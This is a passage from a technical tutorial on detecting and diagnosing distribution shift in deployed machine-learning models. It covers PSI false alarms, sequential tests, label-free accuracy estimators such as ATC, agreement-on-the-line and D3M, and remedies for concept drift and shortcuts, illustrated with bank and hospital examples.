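This measure of overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike a p-value, it doesn't become more extreme just because the sample grows, but someone still has to choose the threshold below which the overlap is too small.

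The study covered less than a month for each model, and accuracy never fell during that time. It is therefore good evidence that significant shifts can be harmless, but it can't show whether the tests would have given useful warning of a real failure. Eck and colleagues acknowledge that the models' stable performance prevented them from studying this.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful with a few labelled cases. Developers have someone label the recent cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measure the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. The most unusual cases may also be the hardest, so accuracy on them can be lower than the model's overall accuracy.

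### False alarms from PSI

PSI has the opposite problem to the KS test when samples are small. If nothing has changed, p_j and q_j differ only by chance. For small differences, ln(p_j/q_j) is about (p_j − q_j)/q_j, so

PSI ≈ Σ_j (p_j − q_j)² / q_j

Multiplied by the number of recent cases n, this is Pearson's chi-square statistic. With k bins and a very large reference sample, its average is k − 1 when there is no drift. Therefore

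expected PSI without drift ≈ (k − 1) / n

With ten bins and 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) averages about 9/50 = 0.18 even when the inputs haven't changed, just below the customary alarm level of 0.2. Chance alone will push the PSI over that level about 35% of the time. If a model has 14 inputs that vary independently, at least one will exceed it on 99.8% of days.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a small experiment that counted such alarms. The experiment used census data with 14 inputs, and the detector used ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2. Each day's cases were drawn at random from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table compares the counts over 30 days, averaged over five runs, with the approximation.

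| Cases per day | Expected PSI | Predicted alarm days, one input | Predicted alarm days, 14 inputs | Alarm days counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 1.6 |

The prediction for 14 inputs assumes that one high PSI is enough to trigger an alarm. Singh doesn't state how the inputs were combined, but the counts at 100 cases and above exceed the approximation either way.

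Rare values may explain the excess, because the approximation fails for bins that should contain only a few cases. If a bin holds 1% of the reference data, a sample of 100 will contain no cases from that bin 37% of the time. Software often replaces the zero with a small number to avoid an infinite PSI. If that number is 0.01%, the empty bin adds 0.046 to the PSI, and five such bins are enough to trigger an alarm.

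A fixed alarm level is too lenient for large samples. If the share of applicants in one bin doubles, as in the earlier example, the PSI is 0.08, which triggers no alarm even with a million applicants. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) criticises the customary levels because they are not based on how often they cause false alarms or miss real shifts.

One correction is to set the alarm level using the chi-square distribution. For ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, the level is 16.9/n, or 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.085 for 200. But for 100,000 cases it is 0.00017, so trivial shifts would set off the alarm, as they did with the KS test in the supply-chain study. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes a related measure whose alarm level depends on the sample size, the number of categories and how sensitive to shifts the bank wants to be, so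 the bank can avoid alarms for shifts it considers harmless.

### Testing every day

Even a test with the right false-alarm rate will cause many false alarms if developers run it often or on many inputs. If they test 14 independent inputs every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% a day. Testing each input at 5% divided by 14 lowers this to about 5% a day, but the chance over 30 days is still about 79%.

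To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% for a whole year, they would have to divide the 5% threshold by 14 × 365. Each test would then need a p-value below about 0.001% to raise an alarm. With two samples of 1,000 applicants, the KS gap would have to exceed 0.111 instead of 0.061, so the bank would miss the change in incomes from the earlier example.

Sequential tests solve this differently, by accounting for repeated checks from the start. Solozobov describes one family, e-processes, which remain valid however often the user checks the data and whenever they stop. E-processes work like a series of bets that the distribution has changed.

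Suppose half of the bank's old applicants earned less than 40,000 a year, and the reference sample is large enough for the bank to know this precisely. It starts with a stake of 1. After each new applicant, it multiplies the stake by 1.2 if the applicant earns less than 40,000 and by 0.8 otherwise. If nothing has changed, both results are equally likely, so on average the bets neither gain nor lose. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

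P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the bank raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks after every applicant for years.

If the share of applicants below 40,000 rises to 60%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.02 per applicant, and the alarm comes after roughly 150 applicants. A one-sided test at the 5% level would typically become significant after about 70 applicants, but it is valid only if the bank runs it once, at a time chosen in advance.

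The bet also loses money while nothing changes. After 1,000 applicants with no change, the stake is typically so small that it would take nearly 1,200 more applicants after a change for the stake to reach 20. The bank can avoid this by starting a new bet every month, but the 5% limit then applies to each bet separately.

Conformal test martingales use the same betting idea, but the bank doesn't need to know the old distribution. They rank each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The bet is that they aren't, so a run of high ranks makes the stake grow.

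These methods limit alarms caused by chance, but not alarms about real but harmless shifts. A sequential test would probably have raised an alarm in the supply-chain study too, because the distribution of forecasts really had changed.

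## Estimating accuracy without correct answers

The supply-chain forecasts set off alarms even though their errors stayed stable. A bank or hospital mainly wants to know about harmful shifts, which lower a model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. Several methods try to detect these shifts without correct answers, using the model's confidence or how often other models give the same answer.

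### Averaging the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. If the model is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its expected accuracy equals its average confidence:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i max_k f_k(x_i)

where f_k(x_i) is the probability the model gives to class k for case i. Suppose the bank's model predicts that everyone will repay, with 96% confidence for salaried applicants and 88% for the self-employed. With equal numbers of each, the estimate is 92%. If the self-employed share rises to three quarters, the estimate falls to 90%, which is correct, and the bank has it a year before the outcomes.

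If the default rate among the self-employed rises from 12% to 20% instead, accuracy falls to 88% but the estimate stays at 92%. The method can also fail without concept drift. A cruder model that gives everyone a 92% chance of repaying is well calibrated on the old mix of applicants. When more self-employed people apply, its accuracy drops to 90% but the estimate stays at 92%. The model therefore has to be well calibrated for each kind of case, not only on average.

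Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on old labelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, found that it reduced the average error of accuracy estimates based on confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points on natural shifts from ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs. That error is still too large for detecting a five-point fall in accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, note that many calibration methods stop working well when the distribution shifts.

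### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases below it equals the model's known error rate on those cases. It then estimates the error rate on new cases as the share that fall below the same threshold. This doesn't require the model's confidence to equal its accuracy.

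Here are invented scores for ten old cases, three of which the model got wrong, and ten new cases. Any threshold between 0.72 and 0.80 puts three old cases below it, so we can use 0.75.

| | Confidence above 0.75 | Confidence below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.64, 0.55 |
| New cases | 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52 |

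Five of the ten new cases are below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 76% for the same cases. It was already too high on the old cases, where it gave 83% but the model was 70% accurate.

The three wrong answers don't have to be the three with the lowest confidence. The error rate consists of wrong answers above and below the threshold, while the share below the threshold consists of wrong and right answers there. Therefore

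true error − estimated error = (share wrong and above t) − (share right and below t)

The threshold makes these two shares equal on the old data. The estimate is correct on new data if they are still equal there.

The table shows the average error of three kinds of estimate, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. In the middle column, the estimated error rate is how often two copies of a network, trained with different random seeds, disagree. The last two rows are for a task with 26 categories of objects.

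| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects, same subtypes as in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is the most accurate of the three in every row, but its estimate is still off by 18 points when the categories contain subtypes missing from training. If a network has learned "chair" from some kinds of chair, its confidence on other kinds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

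Deng and colleagues compared 12 measures that need no labels. ATC and similar measures tracked accuracy well on CIFAR-10 and damaged ImageNet photographs, but less well for some networks on a set of bird species and on objects shown with 3D changes. Measures that also account for how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes generally did better, because a failing model may assign nearly every input to a few classes with high confidence. These measures can mislead when a few classes really have become much more common, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance may limit them.

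### Agreement-on-the-line

The agreement between two models is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, so measuring it takes no labels. Accuracies on ordinary and shifted data often lie near a straight line after rescaling, and Baek and colleagues found that agreement between neural networks then follows nearly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on old data) + b

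A developer trains several networks, measures the agreement of every pair on each dataset, and fits a and b by least squares. Ten networks give 45 pairs. The developer then puts a network's known accuracy on the old data into the same formula to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network that is 95% accurate on the original photographs, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The formula gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to real accuracies, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

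A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. The table compares its average error with ATC's, in percentage points.

| Shift | R² of the agreement line | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife camera traps | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
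| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The method's main advantage is that users can see a poor fit without any labels and know not to trust the result. They also don't need to train many networks, because copies saved during a single training run gave accuracy estimates with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on the new ImageNet photographs. But the agreement and accuracy lines coincide only for neural networks, not for the random forests or logistic regression that many banks use.

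*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to restore the line in some cases where it breaks. Networks with 92% to 95% accuracy on clean photographs scored between 10% and 50% on photographs with added random noise. The researchers then used TENT, which adjusts a network's normalisation layers on unlabelled new data to make its predictions more confident. Afterwards, the networks' results lay almost exactly on a line, and the estimation error fell from 12.0 to 2.3 percentage points.

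The improved estimate applies to the adjusted network, not the one the developers released. It is useful to a team that already planned to adapt its model, but a hospital that has to validate every change would learn little about the model it is using.

### Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a monitor that raises alarms but does not estimate accuracy.

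D3M uses a last layer that gives a normal distribution for each class's score, instead of the single number an ordinary network computes. Before release, developers train the network on labelled data with an objective that rewards correct answers and penalises score distributions that are far from a standard normal one. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.

Next, the developers find out how much disagreement is normal. They draw a batch of m held-out inputs, without labels. For each input, the program draws random scores from the distributions, converts them to class probabilities and draws an answer from these. It then compares the sampled answers with the model's own:

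disagreement = (number of inputs with a different sampled answer) / m

The program repeats this 5,000 times for the same batch and keeps the largest value. It does the same for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 maxima. For a false-alarm rate α of 10%, the alarm level is the value that 10% of these maxima reach or exceed.

After release, the program collects m new inputs, computes their largest disagreement in the same way, and raises an alarm if the result reaches that level. If 100 of the 1,000 old batches had a largest disagreement of 28% or more, a new batch with 31% would trigger an alarm and one with 26% would not. This step needs no training data and little computing.

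In three of the four sets of experiments, D3M sampled answers using the model's probabilities without rescaling them. The chance that a sampled answer differs from the model's own is then one minus the model's confidence, so the average disagreement equals one minus the average confidence. Used this way, D3M reacts mainly to a fall in confidence and will probably miss cases in which the model is confidently wrong.

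### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues' proofs are about an idealised version of D3M for problems with two classes. It picks the model that disagrees most with the released model, from all those in a given family that have a low error on the old data. Let ε_p be the largest such disagreement on the old data and ε_q the largest on the new data.

The proofs assume that the same rule determines the right answers before and after the shift, which excludes concept drift. If none of the accurate alternatives disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If ε_q is larger than ε_p, the idealised version detects the shift with high probability, given enough training examples and new inputs. It fails when some alternative disagrees more on the new data but ε_q is no larger than ε_p,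 because the chance of an alarm then stays around α however many new inputs there are.

These results are about disagreement between models, and they support only weaker conclusions about accuracy. If the correct rule is one of the models considered, a real fall in the released model's accuracy means that at least one accurate alternative, the correct rule itself, disagrees with the released model more on the new data than on the old data. But more disagreement doesn't imply lower accuracy, because the released model could be right about every new case while an alternative that was equally good on the old data is wrong about many.

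Nguyen and colleagues show that more disagreement would imply lower accuracy if disagreement rose by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's old error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs, so disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than κ. No real shift can meet the condition, so the proofs don't limit how often D3M will raise an alarm about a model that is still accurate.

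### How often D3M raises an alarm

For three datasets where the model's accuracy had fallen, the table shows the share of batches that triggered an alarm, averaged over ten training runs.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Cancer tissue, another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

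With 200 inputs, D3M detected nearly every fall in accuracy. Its results varied widely with small batches, and for heart disease with 50 inputs the standard deviation between runs was 33 points. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected the three shifts 82%, 83% and 96% of the time with 50 inputs, but it requires the training data and fine-tunes models during monitoring. A domain classifier did better than both on heart disease, detecting the shift 98% of the time, but it detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift only 4% of the time.

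The false-alarm rate was below 10% in all these runs because Nguyen and colleagues excluded runs with a higher rate. They measured it on old data that the monitor had not seen, and kept training until they had ten runs that passed. A hospital could do this check too. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that best detected the shifts they were testing, and a hospital can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

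They then tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model's performance hardly fell in the half-years after training, and D3M had a low rate of false alarms compared with the other methods. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, the model's performance fell and every method raised alarms. This change was easy to detect because age alone separates the two groups.

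### Why no method can work for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all these methods. Suppose we know the full old distribution, P_s(X, Y), and the distribution of the new inputs, P_t(X). We can work out the accuracy of any given classifier on the new data only if this information, together with our assumptions, leaves just one possible P_t(Y|X).

For two classes, the proof starts with two different possible versions of P_t(Y|X) and a classifier that, wherever they differ, gives the answer that is less likely under the first version than under the second. The classifier's error rate is higher under the first version, but the available data are the same under both, so any method returns the same estimate and is wrong for at least one of them. In the fraud example, the two kinds of payment swapped risks while the inputs stayed the same, and accuracy fell from 90%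 to 10%. Any single estimate is off by at least 40 points either before or after the swap.

Ruling out such extreme changes is not enough. Recall the clinic where 10% of patients had flu, and where 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others had a fever. A rule that diagnoses flu whenever there is a fever was right for 89% of patients. Now the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%. There are two possible explanations:

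| What happened | Flu among patients with a fever | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flu became more common (label shift) | 77% | 87% |
| Another clinic began sending its feverish patients (covariate shift) | 47% | 82% |

The unlabelled records are the same in both cases. If the clinic knows which kind of shift occurred, it can reweight its old labelled cases and get the right figure. For covariate shift the weight is P_t(x)/P_s(x), and for label shift it is P_t(y)/P_s(y). Otherwise, it can't tell whether 87% or 82% is correct.

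The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, so a method can also succeed by assuming something about how the particular model behaves. Each method depends on such an assumption.

| Method | What must be true of the new data | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence still matches the share of right answers | Concept drift, or overconfidence on unfamiliar cases |
| ATC | Wrong answers above the threshold balance right ones below it | New subtypes, or many confident errors |
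| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Models that make the same mistakes, or models other than neural networks |
| D3M | The right answers follow the same rule as before, and errors come with more disagreement | Concept drift, or confident errors |
| Reweighting | The shift is of the assumed kind | A shift of another kind |

Agreement-on-the-line is the only one with a built-in check, and that check can also fail.

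### Models that are wrong together

If two models f and g choose between two classes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Therefore

disagreement = e_f + e_g − 2 × (share of cases both get wrong)

where e_f and e_g are their error rates. Two models that are each wrong half the time can still agree on every case, if they are wrong about the same ones.

This happens when models share a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains ten networks to tell land birds from water birds, and all ten learn to go by the background. Each also makes random slips on 2% of pictures. The background matches the bird in 95% of the old pictures, so each network is right on about 93% of them. In the new pictures the background matches only half the time, so accuracy falls to 50%.

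The slips are as frequent as before, so any two of these networks agree on 96% of both the old and the new pictures. If some networks make more slips than others, some pairs agree more often than others, but each pair still agrees equally often on old and new pictures. All the points therefore lie exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 0, and the method predicts that accuracy is still 93%.

Training more networks with new seeds doesn't help if they all learn the same easy cue, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. D3M has a similar weakness because its sampled answers all come from one network and differ only through the last layer. If the earlier layers have kept only information about the background, changing the last layer can't recover information about the bird.

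Confidence can reveal a shortcut if the model also uses the intended feature. Garg and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which a classifier adds up the evidence from a real feature and a spurious cue. Suppose that when the two conflict, the total evidence for the right answer is spread evenly between −2 and 6. The model is wrong when the total is negative, which is 25% of these cases. Its confidence depends on the total's distance from zero, so totals between −1 and 1 fall below ATC's threshold of 1, and these also make up 25%. When the cue and the feature agree, every total is above 2, so the model makes no errors and no scores fall below the threshold. ATC therefore estimates the error rate correctly however often the cue is wrong in the new data.

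ATC overestimates accuracy if the real feature also becomes much weaker. For example, if the totals in the conflicting cases range only from −2 to 0.5, 80% of the answers are wrong but only 60% have confidence below the threshold. ATC also overestimates accuracy for a network that uses only the background. Such a network has no conflicting evidence to lower its confidence, so it is as confident about a water bird on land as about any other picture of land.

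### Checking a few answers

In many uses, an expert can establish the right answer soon after the prediction, for example by reading an X-ray again. A hospital can then check a random sample of cases. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, it needs about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise or 1.28 for a 90% chance.

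| Usual accuracy | Five-point fall, 80% chance | Five-point fall, 90% chance | Two-point fall, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 220 | 820 |
| 90% | 250 | 360 | 1,470 |
| 80% | 420 | 590 | 2,530 |

For a model that is usually 90% accurate, the hospital checks 250 cases, expects 25 errors, and raises an alarm if it finds at least 33. This sample is large enough if the hospital knows the usual accuracy precisely. If it has to estimate that accuracy from another sample of the same size, both samples need to be about twice as large.

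With 250 checked cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. ATC's estimates were off by about 12 points on average on the cancer tissue, and its users would have had no way of knowing. Checking also works for concept drift and shared shortcuts. But it can't help the bank with new loans, because no expert knows yet who will repay.

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI with tests that use few labels and have stated error rates. They treat a change in the data and a fall in performance as separate hypotheses, each needing its own test.

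One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to use the model's confidence to choose which cases to check. Suppose 80% of cases have high confidence and a 4% error rate, while the other 20% have low confidence and a 34% error rate, so the overall error rate is 10%. If the hospital samples randomly within each group, takes about 38% of its checks from the low-confidence group, and weights the two error rates by the groups' true sizes, it needs about 30% fewer labels than with a simple random sample of the same precision. The estimate is still unbiased if the confidence scores are misleading, but the hospital may then need more labels than with a simple random sample. For example, it needs about 14% more if both groups have a 10% error rate.

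The hospital can also check cases one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. To tell a 10% error rate from 15%, it adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.41 to a running total for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.06 for each right one. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 2.77 and stops without one if the total falls to −1.56. This method gives roughly the same rates of false alarms and missed increases as the fixed sample of 250, but needs on average about 170 cases if the error rate has risen and 125 if it has not.

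## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what to do

Checking recent cases can show that a model has become less accurate, but not why. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Retraining on recent records can correct for concept drift, but it leaves a shortcut in place if those records contain the same cue. If the pipeline is underspecified, retraining produces another model that may fail on different cases.

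Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge, and the model's accuracy has fallen from 90% at release to 80% now. The hospital can work through a series of checks, starting with the easiest.

### Rule out a broken data feed

The programs that copy, join and convert records to produce a model's inputs can break. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Some inputs measure how much each subscriber has listened recently. If a program can no longer match some subscribers to their listening records, it fills in zeros. Active subscribers then look inactive, although they are no more likely to leave than before. In the recorded data, zero listening is now associated with a lower risk of leaving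 than it used to be, which looks like concept drift.

Leest and colleagues simulated this fault by setting the listening inputs to zero for half of the cases. They also simulated a real fall in listening and a mixture of the two. They then used three methods to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. The table gives the average error of each method.

| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Reweight old cases to match the new inputs | Assume only the recording changed |
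|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was very accurate when the subscribers had changed, but when the feed had broken it was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. The hospital should check its feeds before reweighting. It can compare the share of missing values, the age of the data and the software version with those at release. It can also rebuild the inputs for a few recent patients from the original records and compare them with what the model received.

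Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this kind in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* A readmission model from an academic hospital lost 6.1% of accuracy on average at a second hospital, and 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the patients there. Their method searches for subgroups with a large fall, then for inputs that could explain it. It identified the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the difference, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant fall in any subgroup. They don't report whether the correction also removed the part of the fall that came from a changed relation between the inputs and readmission.

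A new coding system can do similar damage. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt sepsis models from the published input lists of two companies and tracked their performance over several years of intensive-care records. The AUC of the models with Epic's inputs fell by 0.08 to 0.20. Retraining the models without diagnosis codes made the fall 0.15 smaller. Those codes had switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases in 2015. The models were replicas, so the figures don't describe the companies' own products.

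### Split the fall into two parts

If the data feeds are sound, the hospital labels a sample of 1,000 recently discharged patients by looking up whether each one came back. The invented results are as follows.

| Admission | Share at release | Accuracy at release | Share now | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 80% | 94% | 60% | 90% |
| Emergency | 20% | 74% | 40% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% |

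Emergency patients were always harder to predict, and there are now twice as many of them. To see how much this matters, the hospital reweights its old labelled cases to the new mix. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for planned admissions and 0.40/0.20 = 2 for emergencies. The reweighted accuracy is

0.60 × 94% + 0.40 × 74% = 86%

So the change in inputs explains 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from lower accuracy within each type of admission, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. With 1,000 recent patients, the margin of error on those 6 points is about 2.4 points either way, assuming the hospital knows the old accuracies precisely.

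Some of the 6 points could still come from a change in the inputs. If emergency patients are also older than they used to be, and older patients are harder to predict, dividing patients into only two groups won't show it. To account for many inputs, the hospital can train a domain classifier to tell earlier cases from recent ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an earlier case a probability p of being recent, the weight for that case is p/(1 − p).

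The split also depends on the order of the calculation. If the hospital first applies the new accuracies to the old mix, it gets 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 65% = 85%, which assigns 5 points to the relation and 5 to the inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the accuracies on a shared mix of cases. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of a kind of case, its share in this mix is proportional to

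p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared mix gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. In the hospital example it contains 72% planned and 28% emergency admissions. The fall then has three parts:

- from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old accuracies: 90% to 88.4%, or 1.6 points due to inputs
- from the old accuracies to the new ones, on the shared mix: 88.4% to 83.0%, or 5.4 points due to the relation
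- from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new accuracies: 83.0% to 80%, or 3.0 points due to inputs

In total, 4.6 points come from the inputs and 5.4 from the relation. The hospital needs a shared mix because it can compare old and new accuracy only on kinds of patient it has seen in both periods. If some patients are unlike any in the old data, no reweighting can show how accurate the model used to be for them.

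### Compare sibling models and test suspected cues

A large input part does not rule out a shortcut or underspecification, because both can stay hidden until the mix of cases changes.

The hospital can therefore retrain the model several times on the original data with different random seeds and score each version on the 1,000 recent patients. If the versions all score about 90% on the test used at release but range from 79% to 88% on the recent patients, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all score about 80% on the recent patients, the likely causes are concept drift or a shortcut that they share.

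To tell these two apart, the hospital changes only a suspected cue, for example by swapping the ward code in each record. If many predictions change and the code has no medical meaning, the model relies on a shortcut. The table gives the typical signs of each cause.

| Cause | Old cases reweighted to the new inputs | Siblings on recent cases | Changing a suspected cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | Misleading | All get worse | Correcting the faulty input restores accuracy |
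| Concept drift | Explain little of the fall | All get worse by similar amounts | Little effect |
| Shortcut | Explain much of it, if the old data contain enough exceptions to the cue | Usually all get worse | Many answers change |
| Underspecification | Explain much of it, if the old data contain enough of the rare cases | Differ widely | Answers change in some siblings but not in others |

These signs are not proof, and several causes can occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues describe how a sepsis model can prompt early treatment, which simultaneously changes patients' measurements, doctors' orders and how both relate to the diagnosis. They consider it an unsolved problem to work out how much each cause contributes. A hospital may have to test the most likely remedy on held-back recent cases.

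### Remedies for concept drift

The smallest repair is recalibration, which corrects the model's probabilities without retraining it:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital fits a and b to recent labelled cases. If the model's odds are consistently twice what they should be, b is 1 and a is −0.69, so an estimate of 50% becomes 33% and 20% becomes 11%. This is the right correction for pure label shift, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. It needs far fewer cases than retraining because there are only two numbers to estimate. But it keeps patients in the same order of risk as long as b is positive, so it can't help if the model now ranks them badly.

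If the ranking is wrong, the model needs new labelled data. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a model that searched radiology reports for follow-up recommendations had become less accurate. Health Imaging reports that a new model, trained on data that included recent reports, found 80% of the recommendations, compared with 66% for the old one. A similar share of each model's alerts were correct, 90% for the new model and 86% for the old one. The researchers had tried several types of model, so the choice of model may explain part of the gain.

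Adding a missing input can be cheaper than collecting a new dataset. Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, but left out education. The model was 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and their method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. After they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

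They also tested remedies for changed inputs. When people aged 25 or under were too common in the training data, reweighting that data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, collecting data on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In both cases, the remedy suggested by the split worked. But the researchers had created these shifts themselves, so the results show that the method can find a known cause, not how often it would find an unknown one.

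### Remedies for shortcuts and underspecification

To remove a shortcut, developers have to change the training so that relying on the shortcut no longer gives high accuracy. Of the 10,000 bird photographs, 9,500 have a matching background. If each of the 500 exceptions counts 19 times, the two groups have equal weight. With this weighting, the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, while a rule that uses the bird still scores 93%, so training favours the rule that uses the bird.

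Balanced training data likewise made Matton and colleagues' maths graders depend much less on the user's opinion. Weighting requires developers to know the cue and have some exceptions to it. It can also fail in a large network that has memorised the exceptions, because the loss on them is then close to zero whatever their weight. New photographs that break the link between cue and label work more reliably but cost more.

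Some methods try to adapt a model to new data without identifying the cue. One, called DANN, trains a network to use only features that look alike in old and new data. In tests with satellite images, it was no more accurate on the new data than ordinary training. Cai and colleagues found that DANN reduced the drop in accuracy due to changes in the features, as intended, but increased the drop due to changes in how those features relate to the labels.

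If the pipeline is underspecified, developers need to add the missing requirement and choose a model from the same pipeline that passes a stress test for it. If no model passes, they need new data on the cases that requirement covers. Retraining without the new requirement is not a lasting fix, because even if one run produces a good model, the next could produce a bad one.

### When retraining makes matters worse

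Retraining while a feed is broken fits the model to the faulty data. If the hospital's count of emergency visits is wrongly zero for half of its patients, the new model will give little weight to a zero. Repairing the feed then changes the inputs again.

A model that prompts treatment also biases the records used to train its successor. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that repeatedly refitting and replacing such a model can make predictions for the same patient swing widely between versions, and that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse results. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from care given without it. A hospital could collect such data by withholding the scores for a random group of patients, but those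 patients would lose any benefit from the scores.

A feedback loop can also cause harm without setting off an alarm. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die soon whatever doctors do, so doctors stop treating them. If treatment would have helped, their deaths make the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) studies models like this, whose measured performance does not drop even though using them harms patients.

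Retraining a model for everyone can harm groups for whom the old model worked. Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, but in one subgroup that it harmed, the AUC was 0.418, worse than guessing. An update limited to the affected people and the demographic inputs reached 0.748 overall and 0.664 in that subgroup. The subgroup was small, and the confidence intervals for its two AUCs (0.246 to 0.592 and 0.468 to 0.836) overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

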